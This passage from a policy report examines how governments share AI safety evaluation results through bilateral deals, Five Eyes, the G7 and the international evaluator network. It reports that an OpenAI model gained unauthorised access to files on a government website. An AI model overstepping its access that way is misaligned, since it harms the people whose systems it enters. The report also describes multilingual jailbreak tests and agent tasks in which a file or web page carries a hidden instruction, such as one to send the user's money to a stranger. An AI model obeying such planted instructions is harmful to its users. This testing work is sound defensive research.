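Finally, outsiders may suspect that a finding serves the interests of the country that produced it. Britain and the United States reported on the dangers of K3, a Chinese model that competes with American ones. Even if the report is accurate, a government in Africa or Latin America could wonder whether it would have heard as much about an American model. Wider membership makes a finding easier to challenge, but it doesn't make the original tester neutral.

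Wide publicity can also backfire when a result shows that someone has broken a rule. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), argue from the nuclear field that publicising violations often weakens the rules, because it reveals that cheating is more common than people had thought and makes the cheating look more threatening to other states. If a forum announced that four developers had broken their safety commitments, a fifth might decide that its own were not worth keeping. The argument has less bearing on an ordinary capability score, which does not reveal a violation.

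### Keeping secrets in a large organisation

The choice between a small group and a broad forum seems less stark if a few governments can see the evidence while a larger number hear the conclusion. Carnegie and Carson mostly study organisations that try to arrange this. In the draft chapter, they describe a mismatch between the governments a state must persuade and the few it trusts with raw intelligence. For example, on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence but also need the support of Ghana and Estonia.

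They call the resulting problem a disclosure dilemma. It arises when a government would gain by revealing what it knows about someone else's conduct but would suffer if everyone found out the details. The introduction to the book gives an example from the wars in the former Yugoslavia. Germany released drone photographs of mass graves, and Serbian leaders, warned by the release, went back to destroy the graves and scatter the evidence. They call proof of a rival's guilt an "incrimination benefit" and the harm done when others change their behaviour an "adaptation cost".

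Leaving out the sensitive details has two drawbacks. The recipient may need them to use the information, as a court does when it decides whether somebody committed a crime. The recipient may also refuse to believe a conclusion without the evidence when it comes from a government with an interest in the outcome. In a trade dispute with the European Union over shipbuilding, South Korea declined to reveal its firms' input costs, saying this would hurt them commercially. The EU couldn't tell whether Korea was protecting real secrets or hiding evidence of a subsidy. Foreign governments face much the same problem when a developer won't show its transcripts.

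Carnegie and Carson's answer is an organisation that receives sensitive material from a government in confidence, has its experts check it against other sources, and announces its conclusion to all members without revealing the details. To work, it needs strong security and a reputation for impartial technical judgement. In the leak calculation, such an organisation would count as one recipient. If it had the same 2 percent chance of leaking the material, 193 governments could learn its conclusion at about a fiftieth of the risk of sending the evidence to all of them.

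The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia came to work this way. American officials at first resisted giving it classified evidence. After the tribunal developed procedures to protect confidential information, they supplied intelligence that helped prosecutors indict senior leaders, including Slobodan Milošević. Carnegie and Carson found that almost half of international organisations have some process for protecting sensitive information. Their data cover 106 organisations, according to *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of their book in Ethics & International Affairs.

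Carnegie and Carson's best evidence that states disclose more when shared intelligence is protected comes from the nuclear case. For *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), they collected data on the intelligence that governments gave to the IAEA and analysed every known case of nuclear proliferation. They concluded that stronger protection at the IAEA led to more intelligence sharing and fewer suspected nuclear facilities. In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) also judged that sharing intelligence with verification bodies is critical to arms control, although it creates risks for both them and intelligence agencies.

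The IAEA changed its practice in the early 1990s, after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme, and Carnegie and Carson themselves say that the end of the Cold War made reform politically possible. Both events could have made governments more willing to share intelligence, regardless of the agency's security. Comparing the periods before and after the reform can't fully separate the effects of these events from the effect of the reform. Similar evidence from the World Trade Organization (WTO) still makes the finding more persuasive. According to the draft, reforms there made disclosures of commercially sensitive information more common, and trade grew in the sectors where such information matters most.

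Carnegie and Carson also report that the organisations they studied rarely leak. This evidence is weaker, since much of it comes from interviews with practitioners, who have reasons to call their own systems secure, but the practitioners' explanations are believable. States often give sensitive material only to a short list of vetted staff, and small offices with a narrow job handle it better than large bureaucracies. Sharing with the WTO's dispute settlement staff is less risky than sharing with the UN as a whole, where most diplomats assume that intelligence services read their messages. The number of people with access therefore matters more than the number of member states. However, at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, leaks and a loss of legitimacy led to weaker confidentiality rules.

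A body that holds confidential results also gives power to the governments that supply them. The United States gives the IAEA more intelligence than any other country does, so the agency has looked harder at countries such as Iran than at American allies such as Pakistan, according to Ethics & International Affairs. Honest staff can't fix this, because they don't know what a government has withheld. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme, but said nothing publicly.

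Selective disclosure would be a danger when governments share AI evaluation results. Carnegie and Carson expect governments to reveal information about rivals and to protect themselves and their friends, so the United States would probably be more willing to share findings about K3 than about an unreleased American model. Britain's public reports on Mythos Preview and Astra are a partial exception, since they describe models from its closest ally. But Britain depends on the goodwill of the companies that make these models, and outsiders can't see what it has left out of the reports.

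The comparison also needs care because Carnegie and Carson study information about whether somebody has broken an international rule. A government that proves a rival's guilt gains something definite. A high score on a hacking test usually breaks no rule, and the government that shares it gains a better-protected partner, which may be a weaker motive than catching an enemy. Even a very secure organisation for AI findings might therefore receive less information than the IAEA does. The WTO may be the closer parallel, because there too the secrets belong to companies and a government has to win their trust before it can share anything.

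The UK-led *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, launched in 2023 with the backing of 28 countries and the EU, was not designed for this job. Pouget and colleagues noted in 2024 that it relied on published sources and had no mechanism for taking in classified or proprietary data. An organisation that took in such data would need secure systems and staff able to understand a cyberattack transcript. The hardest requirement would be a reputation for fairness in the US, China and most other countries. Carnegie and Carson think a small technical body with few other powers could do the job, but it would have to earn that reputation before governments trusted it with much sensitive data.

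### Which findings need international treatment

Some findings hardly need to be shared outside the country that produced them. Dennis and colleagues proposed a framework in 2024 for identifying the AI governance issues that call for international cooperation, and Thurnherr lists its four factors: effects that cross borders, the need for compatible systems, uneven capacity to govern, and the risk that companies will move to wherever the rules are weakest. These factors help governments decide whether to share a result abroad. They can also suggest how widely to share it if governments apply them separately to each part of the result.

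Most dangerous capabilities have strong effects across borders. A model released in one country can be used to attack a network in another, so an evaluation's main finding concerns nearly every government. A flaw in a closed model's safeguards can hurt people just as widely, but only the developer can repair it. Telling a hundred governments about the flaw before it is repaired would greatly increase the chance of a leak and do very little to protect anyone.

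Compatibility matters more for methods than for results, because scores from different test set-ups are hard to compare. The governments that run tests need to agree on details such as token limits, and publishing what they agree on helps other countries. A ministry that runs no tests mainly needs to know that the scores it receives are comparable.

Where access is voluntary, a developer can choose which governments may test its models, even though it can't escape a bad result by opening an office abroad. If one institute shares its findings with twenty countries and another promises to share with none, the developer may well prefer the second. The governments that have access could prevent this by agreeing on what they will pass on and to whom. Since there are so few of them, a small group is the natural place to reach that agreement.

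Governments differ in capacity, which is the strongest reason for sharing widely but also limits what is worth sending. A government with two cyber specialists can't check a transcript from a run of 100 million tokens, and storing one securely would be a burden. It could make good use of a short warning that gives the model's name, what the model did in the test, how sure the evaluators are, and which systems to fix first.

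## Sharing between allies: bilateral agreements, Five Eyes and the G7

A government with a finding too sensitive for a broad forum will usually consider sharing it with its closest allies first. The American and British institutes have the longest public record of sharing this way. Britain has since signed agreements with several other allies, and the G7 has begun to discuss AI incidents, but there is much less evidence of what governments have shared through these newer arrangements.

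### The American and British joint tests

The two institutes exchanged results before they published any joint tests. According to Anthropic's model card for the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, UK AISI tested a near-final version of the model and shared its results with the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), which later became CAISI. The post expresses a suspicion that Anthropic gave UK AISI only shallow access, so its testers might have missed dangerous capabilities that users would find later. If so, the results US AISI received underestimated the model's dangerous capabilities.

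In August 2024 US AISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. It planned to work closely with the British institute to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). The developers therefore knew early on that a second government would be involved.

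The first joint report covered an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on October 22, 2024. Four weeks later, US AISI and UK AISI published a summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, and a long technical report. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) noted that the institutes had run "separate but complementary tests" of biological, cyber, software and safety capabilities. Only the American results for biology appeared, which leaves open whether the British institute had none or withheld them.

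If two institutes use separate tests, the tests are less likely to share a flaw, but they are worse for checking a particular score. If one institute finds a model weak at hacking and the other finds it strong, the difference may come from the tasks they chose.

The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) also includes the prompt for the automated grader that US AISI used in its tests of the model's safeguards. Publishing the prompt was sensible because other evaluators can reuse it and it should be of little use to an attacker.

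The institutes then tested OpenAI's o1, which the company released on December 5, 2024. They again published a summary, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, and a technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024). OpenAI mentioned the tests in its system card for o1 but left out the results, which were available only from the governments.

| Model | Who tested it | Public account |
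|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | UK AISI, which shared its results with US AISI | Anthropic's model card |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded version | Both institutes, with separate tests | Joint summary and technical report, November 2024 |
| OpenAI o1 | Both institutes | Joint summary and technical report, December 2024 |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | Joint preliminary assessment, 2026 |

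To write these reports, the institutes had to exchange scores and at least an outline of their methods. They didn't need to exchange transcripts, and there is no public evidence of whether they did.

The K3 assessment of July 2026 shows that joint testing has continued under CAISI. K3 came from a Chinese company, though, so the institutes did not need an American developer's permission to publish their findings. The assessment also compared K3 with leading American models whose safeguards the institutes had disabled, so they still shared some results on closed American models with each other.

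The institutes also worked with the same developers on safeguards. In October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI reported voluntary collaborations with both UK AISI and CAISI, according to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. Since o1, the institutes do not seem to have published a joint report on an American model before its release, though they may have continued testing such models together in private. In January 2026 an MP asked whether UK AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had received Google's Gemini 3. The government replied that it does not give "a running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That policy protects developers' plans, but it makes it hard for outsiders to notice when a developer stops sending models.

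### Canada and the Five Eyes route

Britain's partnership with Canada is the clearest public attempt to send different kinds of information through different allied channels. AISI's *Fourth progress report* announced the first agreement between the two countries' institutes in May 2024. The governments renewed it on October 13, 2026, and the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out the terms.

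The governments promise better information sharing, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". Under a separate heading on technical cooperation, they promise regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, emerging risks, evaluation methods and best practice, and say they are "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. These technical exchanges presumably run directly between the two institutes, because the announcement recommits the institutes to working together.

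This division lets evaluators discuss token limits or ways of detecting cheating without going through an intelligence agency. Sensitive material can be sent over systems the Five Eyes countries already use for secrets, among staff who already have security clearance. Neither institute has to build its own secret network, which would be expensive and slow for a small organisation.

However, the people cleared to read a transcript may lack the expertise to interpret it. An intelligence analyst might recognise a successful attack on a network but not realise that the evaluator had given the model an unusually high token limit. Staff exchanges could help, because a Canadian evaluator working in London could examine the British tests directly. So far the governments have promised only to explore such exchanges.

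The meaning of "sensitive reporting" is also unclear. It could include the transcripts of a dangerous cyber test, or only conventional intelligence, such as a report that a hostile state is using AI to write malware. The technical exchanges also cover capabilities and risks, so a finding about a new hacking capability could reasonably go by either route. If officials routinely choose the secret route, the institutes could discuss methods at length but receive very few results.

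A government can use Five Eyes channels to share information with only some of the members. If each partner has a 2 percent chance of leaking, the invented rate used earlier, telling Canada alone carries a 2 percent risk, while telling all four partners carries about 8 percent. Britain might accept the higher risk to warn of an attack on shared systems, but it has good reason to name each recipient individually when sharing a developer's proprietary information.

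In June 2026, according to the Cabinet Office, the Five Eyes countries issued a joint public call through their cyber security partnership for organisations to act on rapidly evolving cyber risks from AI. The announcement does not link the call to any particular evaluation, but it illustrates how a closed group can advise the public without releasing its evidence. Companies outside the five countries benefit only if they hear the advice and trust the governments giving it.

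Britain's other recent agreements contain less about secret material. ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* reports that the Australian memorandum of May 2026 provides for joint research on measuring, testing and managing risks, and for sharing information on emerging capabilities. On June 30 AISI announced a joint statement with Germany about understanding and managing the risks of advanced AI. Germany needs an agreement more than Australia does, because it doesn't belong to Five Eyes and had no direct access to Mythos Preview that spring. But the joint statement doesn't give German officials access to a model, and nothing public suggests that Britain has passed them unpublished results.

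The Canadian agreement came one day after Britain announced that it could still test the newest American models before release. That access had been in doubt for much of the previous month, so the value of anything Britain could offer Canada had also been uncertain.

### The dispute over Britain's access

Earlier in 2026 the British government treated its access to American models as something UK AISI had earned. In June a peer asked whether dependence on American companies in health, education and security was creating a critical vulnerability. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister replied that developers respect the institute and said, "That is why it has early access".

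That same month, the United States showed how fragile such access could be. It imposed temporary export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which essentially banned foreign users, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language article that draws on the Financial Times, reports that the authorities acted after finding a jailbreak and that Anthropic took its most advanced models off the world market for several weeks. The European Commission objected that security was a common concern and that the measures should not discriminate against partners.

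On September 1 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, with relaxed safeguards, for approved organisations only, all of them American. UK AISI did not receive the model for testing, the first time it had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. OpenAI, by contrast, gave UK AISI its most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before public release.

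The institute gave its own account in a letter to Parliament. On September 7 Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, wrote to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete. He complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026) that the committee had asked for a meeting in July and had heard nothing definite for almost two months. His letter concerned an inquiry into AI and the workforce and did not mention Mythos.

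De Zoete wrote to the committee that month that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", as quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. He added that the institute was in daily conversation with its industry partners. He also said, as quoted in Mint, that the institute's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", which is a narrower claim than being able to test every important model.

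Some British officials suspected that Anthropic had acted at Washington's request, but Minval Politika described the suspicion as unconfirmed. Stronger evidence came on September 24, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Its two anonymous sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director.

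Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. The British government publicly said only that the institute continued to work closely with the US government and both companies. The request is therefore fairly well supported, although everyone who confirmed it did so anonymously. The evidence linking it to Mythos 5.1 is weaker. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* presents the request as the reason Anthropic held that model back, whereas Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far.

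The American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. This is partly reasonable, because a model that finds unknown flaws in software gives an advantage to whoever has it first, and a government might want to repair its own networks before more people can use the model. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software, so a delay that protects American systems can leave British ones exposed for longer.

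The official also said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out", which is hard to check. UK AISI had tested Astra before its release, which fits the policy only if the Americans had finished with Astra first. The administration's testing framework was still unpublished, so an ally in Britain's position could not look up how long it would have to wait. On September 9, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocacy organisations had asked President Trump to release the framework, objecting to a confidential process that gave the federal government priority access to models.

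Even a short wait can matter. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that two days before Politico's story, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Once a model is on sale, a foreign institute can test it as an ordinary customer, but only with the model's normal safeguards in place, and it can no longer warn anyone before the model's release.

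On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the White House. The Telegraph credited the reversal to lobbying by Narayan, the British AI minister. The Straits Times carried a Reuters summary of the report, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

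The next day, Narayan said publicly that Britain had worked with the US government and the developers "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He also mentioned talks at the UN and at a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King in Scotland. The word "retain" is consistent with the government's position, since it had never admitted losing access, and the Indian Express noted that ministers had not confirmed any wider loss. Bloomberg's report on NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, nevertheless described the outcome as a reversal of American policy.

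Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and Google was not one of the two companies in Politico's report. His speech therefore did not establish that UK AISI had received Mythos 5.1 or the other models at issue. Stronger evidence that OpenAI had given the institute access came in December, when the institute published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer could not have arranged. There is no comparable public evidence that the institute ever received Mythos 5.1.

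### Depending on an ally's developers

Britain has one of the best test teams in the world, and Bloomberg describes UK AISI as the best-funded government body of its kind, but it still did not get access to Mythos 5.1. An ally without leading developers of its own needs the consent of foreign companies, which need to stay on good terms with their own government. Either the companies or that government can end the access without breaking a law or a treaty.

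The dispute also exposed a weakness in agreements between institutes, because the request reportedly came from the White House, not CAISI. A government negotiating a bilateral agreement should therefore ask which American office can override the agreement, and try to get that office's commitment too.

The decision on Mythos 5.1 raised fears among British officials that, in the longer term, only the US government would review frontier AI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Britain would then rely on American summaries of American tests. It could still publish good advice, but it could not independently check whether a summary had left out something embarrassing to an American company.

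*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the restrictions as part of a broader pattern in which companies increasingly limit releases on security grounds and the US government tries to show that it can control its frontier AI. If so, a change of minister or a friendly summit would resolve the dispute over September's request only temporarily.

Building a British rival to the American companies is not a practical solution. In a white paper announced by the University of Surrey, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski argue that governments need to consider sovereign control of powerful AI, but that competing with the United States and China is almost impossible because of the money, infrastructure and skilled people those countries have committed. They look for more realistic ways to keep some freedom of action. The minister in the Lords similarly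 proposed that Britain become strong in parts of the supply chain that other countries can't do without, such as AI hardware.

Such leverage would take years to build. In the meantime, Britain's best argument is probably that its tests are useful to the Americans. A second institute with its own methods can catch mistakes in the first one's work, and the separate tests of 2024 were well suited to this. Developers also get feedback on their safeguards. Access did return within weeks, but the negotiations were private, so outsiders can't tell how much the institute's usefulness mattered compared with Narayan's lobbying or the wider relationship between the two countries.

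Canada, Australia and Germany are in an even weaker position. The reported reversal concerned Britain, and no public evidence indicates that the United States extended it to other allies. If these countries get early findings through Britain, they depend on both its access and its willingness to share. The supplier may also forbid Britain to pass the findings on. Small allies would be safer with more than one source, including their own tests of open-weight models.

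Australia had a direct reason to want such findings. In the week of Politico's report, its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website, according to Business Standard. A US government evaluation might not have prevented this, but the case suggests that other countries also have a stake in how American models behave before release.

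### The G7

The G7 would spread findings beyond the English-speaking allies in Five Eyes. Its discussions include France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the EU as well as the United States, Britain and Canada, and the group is small enough for its members to deal with each other in confidence.

At their June 2026 summit, G7 leaders promised closer ties on AI and discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Such a scheme could help if it made clear to developers which governments may receive a model and when. Trump's executive order of the same month also uses the term "trusted partners", for those who receive a model after the US government has had it for up to 30 days. If the G7 scheme worked the same way, members would get access later than the US government.

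The leaders' discussions, whatever they covered, did not spare Britain from September's request. Britain belongs to both the G7 and Five Eyes and is the Americans' longest-standing partner in testing. If even Britain had to wait, Italy or Japan could hardly count on a general promise of trust. They would need terms that specified the models covered, the maximum delay and who could make exceptions.

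The G7's digital and technology ministers met online on October 20, for the first time since their May meeting in Paris. Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* reported that they discussed how to share information and make sure that governments report and respond quickly to cyberattacks involving advanced AI. Observers had already blamed the misuse of AI for part of a sharp rise in break-ins to Japanese companies' computer systems, according to Jiji.

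The ministers mainly discussed incident reporting. If an AI agent attacks a Japanese company on Monday, a quick report could help a German company block the same technique on Tuesday. But a government could take part fully in rapid reporting without ever sharing a test result.

The ministers also agreed to consider common methods for assessing AI risks. Common methods could make later exchanges of scores more useful, but the agreement is an early step and doesn't commit anyone to sharing results.

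There is no public evidence that governments have shared an evaluation result through the G7. Its members may have exchanged findings privately, perhaps in pairs around a meeting, but the G7's public output so far has been political commitments. A government would do better to share a transcript bilaterally, where it can choose the recipient and agree the conditions. The G7 seems better suited to a warning that all its members can act on, and the October discussions were at least a start on how to send one quickly.

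## Sharing through the international network of public evaluators

In October 2026, G7 ministers agreed to consider common ways of assessing AI risks. Public evaluators from nine countries and the European Union had already been comparing their test methods since November 2024 in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They have run three joint testing exercises and published the results. It is much harder to find a case in which one member used the Network to tell the others something they could not have found out for themselves.

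### From San Francisco to Seoul

Governments agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to create the Network, according to *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, by the think tank IAPS. The US Commerce and State departments hosted its first meeting in San Francisco that November. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* lists the founding members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which became chair. The same ten were still members when they met in Seoul in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Germany takes part only through the European Union, Kenya is the only African member, and China, India and Brazil are not members.

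The network's founders made only a cautious commitment to share results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* says that their work on testing "may include" joint exercises and "sharing results from domestic evaluations, as appropriate". The announcement in the European Office of Cyprus' *First meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* has "insights" instead of "results", and a member could share an insight in conversation without handing over a file. Under either wording, the government that holds a finding decides what is appropriate, so a member could share nothing without breaking its commitment.

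On the day of the first meeting, the American government also announced a separate group for its most sensitive testing, the TRAINS Taskforce. In it, the Commerce Department's testers work with the NSA and the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security on national security risks. NIST mentions no foreign participants.

The Network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members adopted the present name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became Network Coordinator. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, an announcement by the British technology department (DSIT), described the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. Adam Beaumont, then interim director of UK AISI, said the institute would concentrate on helping partners develop "rigorous, practical ways of testing advanced AI".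 The announcement does not give the coordinator power to make other members share their results.

The American member, CAISI, takes part in the Network to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). These aims are compatible with sharing results among the ten members, but they make it harder to present the Network to the rest of the world as a neutral scientific body.

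### Three joint exercises

| Findings published | Models | Tests | Leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, knowledge in 14 languages | US, UK, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Harmful requests in ten languages | Singapore, Japan, UK |
| July 2025 | Unnamed open and closed models | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages, hacking exercises | Singapore for fraud and leaks, UK for hacking |

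The American, British and Singaporean institutes carried out the first exercise in October and November 2024, with weekly calls between their experts. They tested Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, using public tests that were probably already too easy for the best models. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, explains that the institutes wanted to learn how to test together and did not expect to discover anything about Llama.

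| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, percent correct | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| SQuAD2.0, F1 score | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, but Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the American one. To find out why, the institutes exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and that their software extracted the final answer differently. After they fixed these differences, the Singaporean and American scores nearly matched.

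The gap was larger on SQuAD2.0, which tests whether a model can answer questions about a passage and recognise the ones that the passage leaves unanswered. The Americans had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving their instructions for this test. The British gave it basic instructions and no examples, and their F1 score, which combines two measures of accuracy called precision and recall, was 9.4 points lower. Both scores are accurate, but the American one shows what the model can do with skilled prompting and the British one shows what it does with little help. A ministry that received only one of the scores could not tell which kind it had. On a hacking test, a gap of that size might determine whether the ministry issued a warning.

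The American institute also tested Llama's knowledge in 14 languages and found it strongest in English and far weaker in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. After discussing the result, the members concluded that they needed native speakers to test other languages properly. An international group can supply those speakers more easily than any one institute.

*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the Network's first paper on the second exercise, lists Singapore, Japan and Britain as the exercise's leaders. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account and describes more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. These were requests for help with crimes, privacy violations and plagiarism, or attempts to get past the model's safeguards. Singapore ran two open-weight models in all ten languages. People at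 each institute then graded the answers in the languages they knew.

One model gave acceptable answers 85.1 percent of the time and the other 73.7 percent. Safeguards were mostly a little weaker in other languages than in English, and weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of jailbreak attempts acceptably. Vij and colleagues do not reveal which model earned which score, although anyone can download both. Anonymity suits an exercise about methods, and it may have kept the two developers from feeling singled out. It also means that a government deciding whether to use Gemma 2 can learn almost nothing about that model from the report.

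The members also used a third model to grade the answers, since automatic grading is much cheaper than human grading. Its grades differed from the human graders' on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers and 15 percent of the Telugu ones. Often the answer opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information anyway, and the automatic grader passed it because of the warning. Human grading had problems too. Canada's team translated its prompts for Hong Kong but graded the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, under which some of the requests no longer counted as misuse.

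### Why the third exercise studied method

The third exercise was the largest and covered agents, which are models that use tools and carry out tasks by themselves. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that agent testing was too new for scores to be the main concern. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* points to the earlier lesson that small changes in method can greatly change the outcome. While a model answering a mathematics problem writes one reply, an agent may take dozens of steps, and a broken tool or a badly translated file name at any step can ruin the attempt.

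For the work on fraud and data leaks, Singapore ran two agents on 156 simulated tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks, the user openly requested something harmful, such as a fake identity. In others, the user made an innocent request that involved a file or web page with a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, Korea varied the settings and sizes of the models, and France tried a different prompt for the automatic grader.

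The larger agent, a closed model, passed 46 percent of the tasks on average, and the smaller, open one passed 23 percent. These figures don't measure danger alone, because an agent could fail by doing harm but also, on some tasks, by refusing a harmless request or being unable to use the tools. The results come from a single run in each language, and a difference of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks. Two automatic graders disagreed with human graders in 23 and 28 percent of cases on average. They were more lenient in most languages, so a government that relied on them would have thought the agents safer than the human graders did.

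The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) confirms that only three members, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office, ran the hacking tests. They tested two open models on exercises from two public collections, starting with identical settings and then each varying different ones. One model became less accurate as the testers raised its temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, while the other hardly changed. The agents ran into bugs in the test machines on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed. They could still have solved those tasks another way, but the bugs may have made them look less capable than they were.

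Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens per attempt produced almost no extra successes. UK AISI warned that stronger models might behave differently, and within a year it allowed up to 100 million tokens on its simulated networks. If the members had turned the 2025 finding into a fixed standard, they would soon have underestimated new models.

The exercise also produced one of the few public examples of evaluators in several governments working from the same transcripts. Canada, Kenya and Korea analysed records of hacking attempts from tests they had not run. The material was not very sensitive, since the hacking exercises were public and the models were open, but the example shows that institutes can usefully divide up the slow work of reading transcripts.

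The United States helped lead the first exercise but is not listed among the participants in the second or third, and neither report explains why. Its absence matters because the American institute has better access to unreleased models than most of the other members combined.

### What the members have agreed

In February 2026 the members published eight points of consensus, which appear in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Several would help a government decide whether to rely on a foreign result. Evaluators should describe their methods and choices in enough detail for others to repeat the test. They should design the test either to find the model's best performance or to reflect ordinary use, a distinction that would have explained the gap on SQuAD2.0. They should also check for faults, for example by reading transcripts, and report the uncertainty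 in their results.

The members left other questions open, including what information evaluators should share or withhold. They did not settle how flexible a standard report template should be, so a recipient may still have to ask for missing details. They also disagreed about whether an evaluation needs a risk model, which explains how what it measures could lead to harm. Without one, two governments could accept the same score and still disagree about whether to worry.

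The Network's members gave more detailed advice in July 2026 in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, written mainly for independent evaluators. It says that evaluators comparing models should always score answers in the same way, but may prompt each model differently to see the best each can do. They should develop their prompts on one part of the questions and keep another part, typically 20 to 30 percent, for the final test. Otherwise the prompts may work well only on the questions used to develop them.

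Evaluators should also keep complete logs and record the exact version of the model, the settings, whether the safeguards were on, and which company's servers ran it. The servers matter because two companies can offer nominally the same model in forms that perform differently, so two governments could follow every other recommendation and still get different scores.

The guidance does not cover tests of agents, tests of safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task, or how to interpret results. Governments get most of their sensitive findings from such tests and studies. For example, Mythos Preview's attack on a simulated network was an agent test, and jailbreaks come from safeguard tests. The members plan to cover agents next, and for now the guidance refers readers to other organisations' documents on the subject.

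### No known channel for secrets

The Network's published record covers meetings, joint exercises and guidance, but no secure system for exchanging files, common rules on who may read them, or procedure for urgent warnings. Such arrangements could exist in secret, but the members' other agreements suggest that they don't. Britain and Canada both belong to the Network, yet under the partnership announced by the Cabinet Office, sensitive reporting goes through Five Eyes. When the UK government announced its memorandum with Australia, it mentioned the Network only as a place for sharing best practice.

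Outside experts have suggested ways to fill the gap. *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, called for protocols for sharing data and for communicating in an emergency, and IAPS has considered a tiered structure for the Network. Thurnherr would keep results on unreleased models out of the Network altogether.

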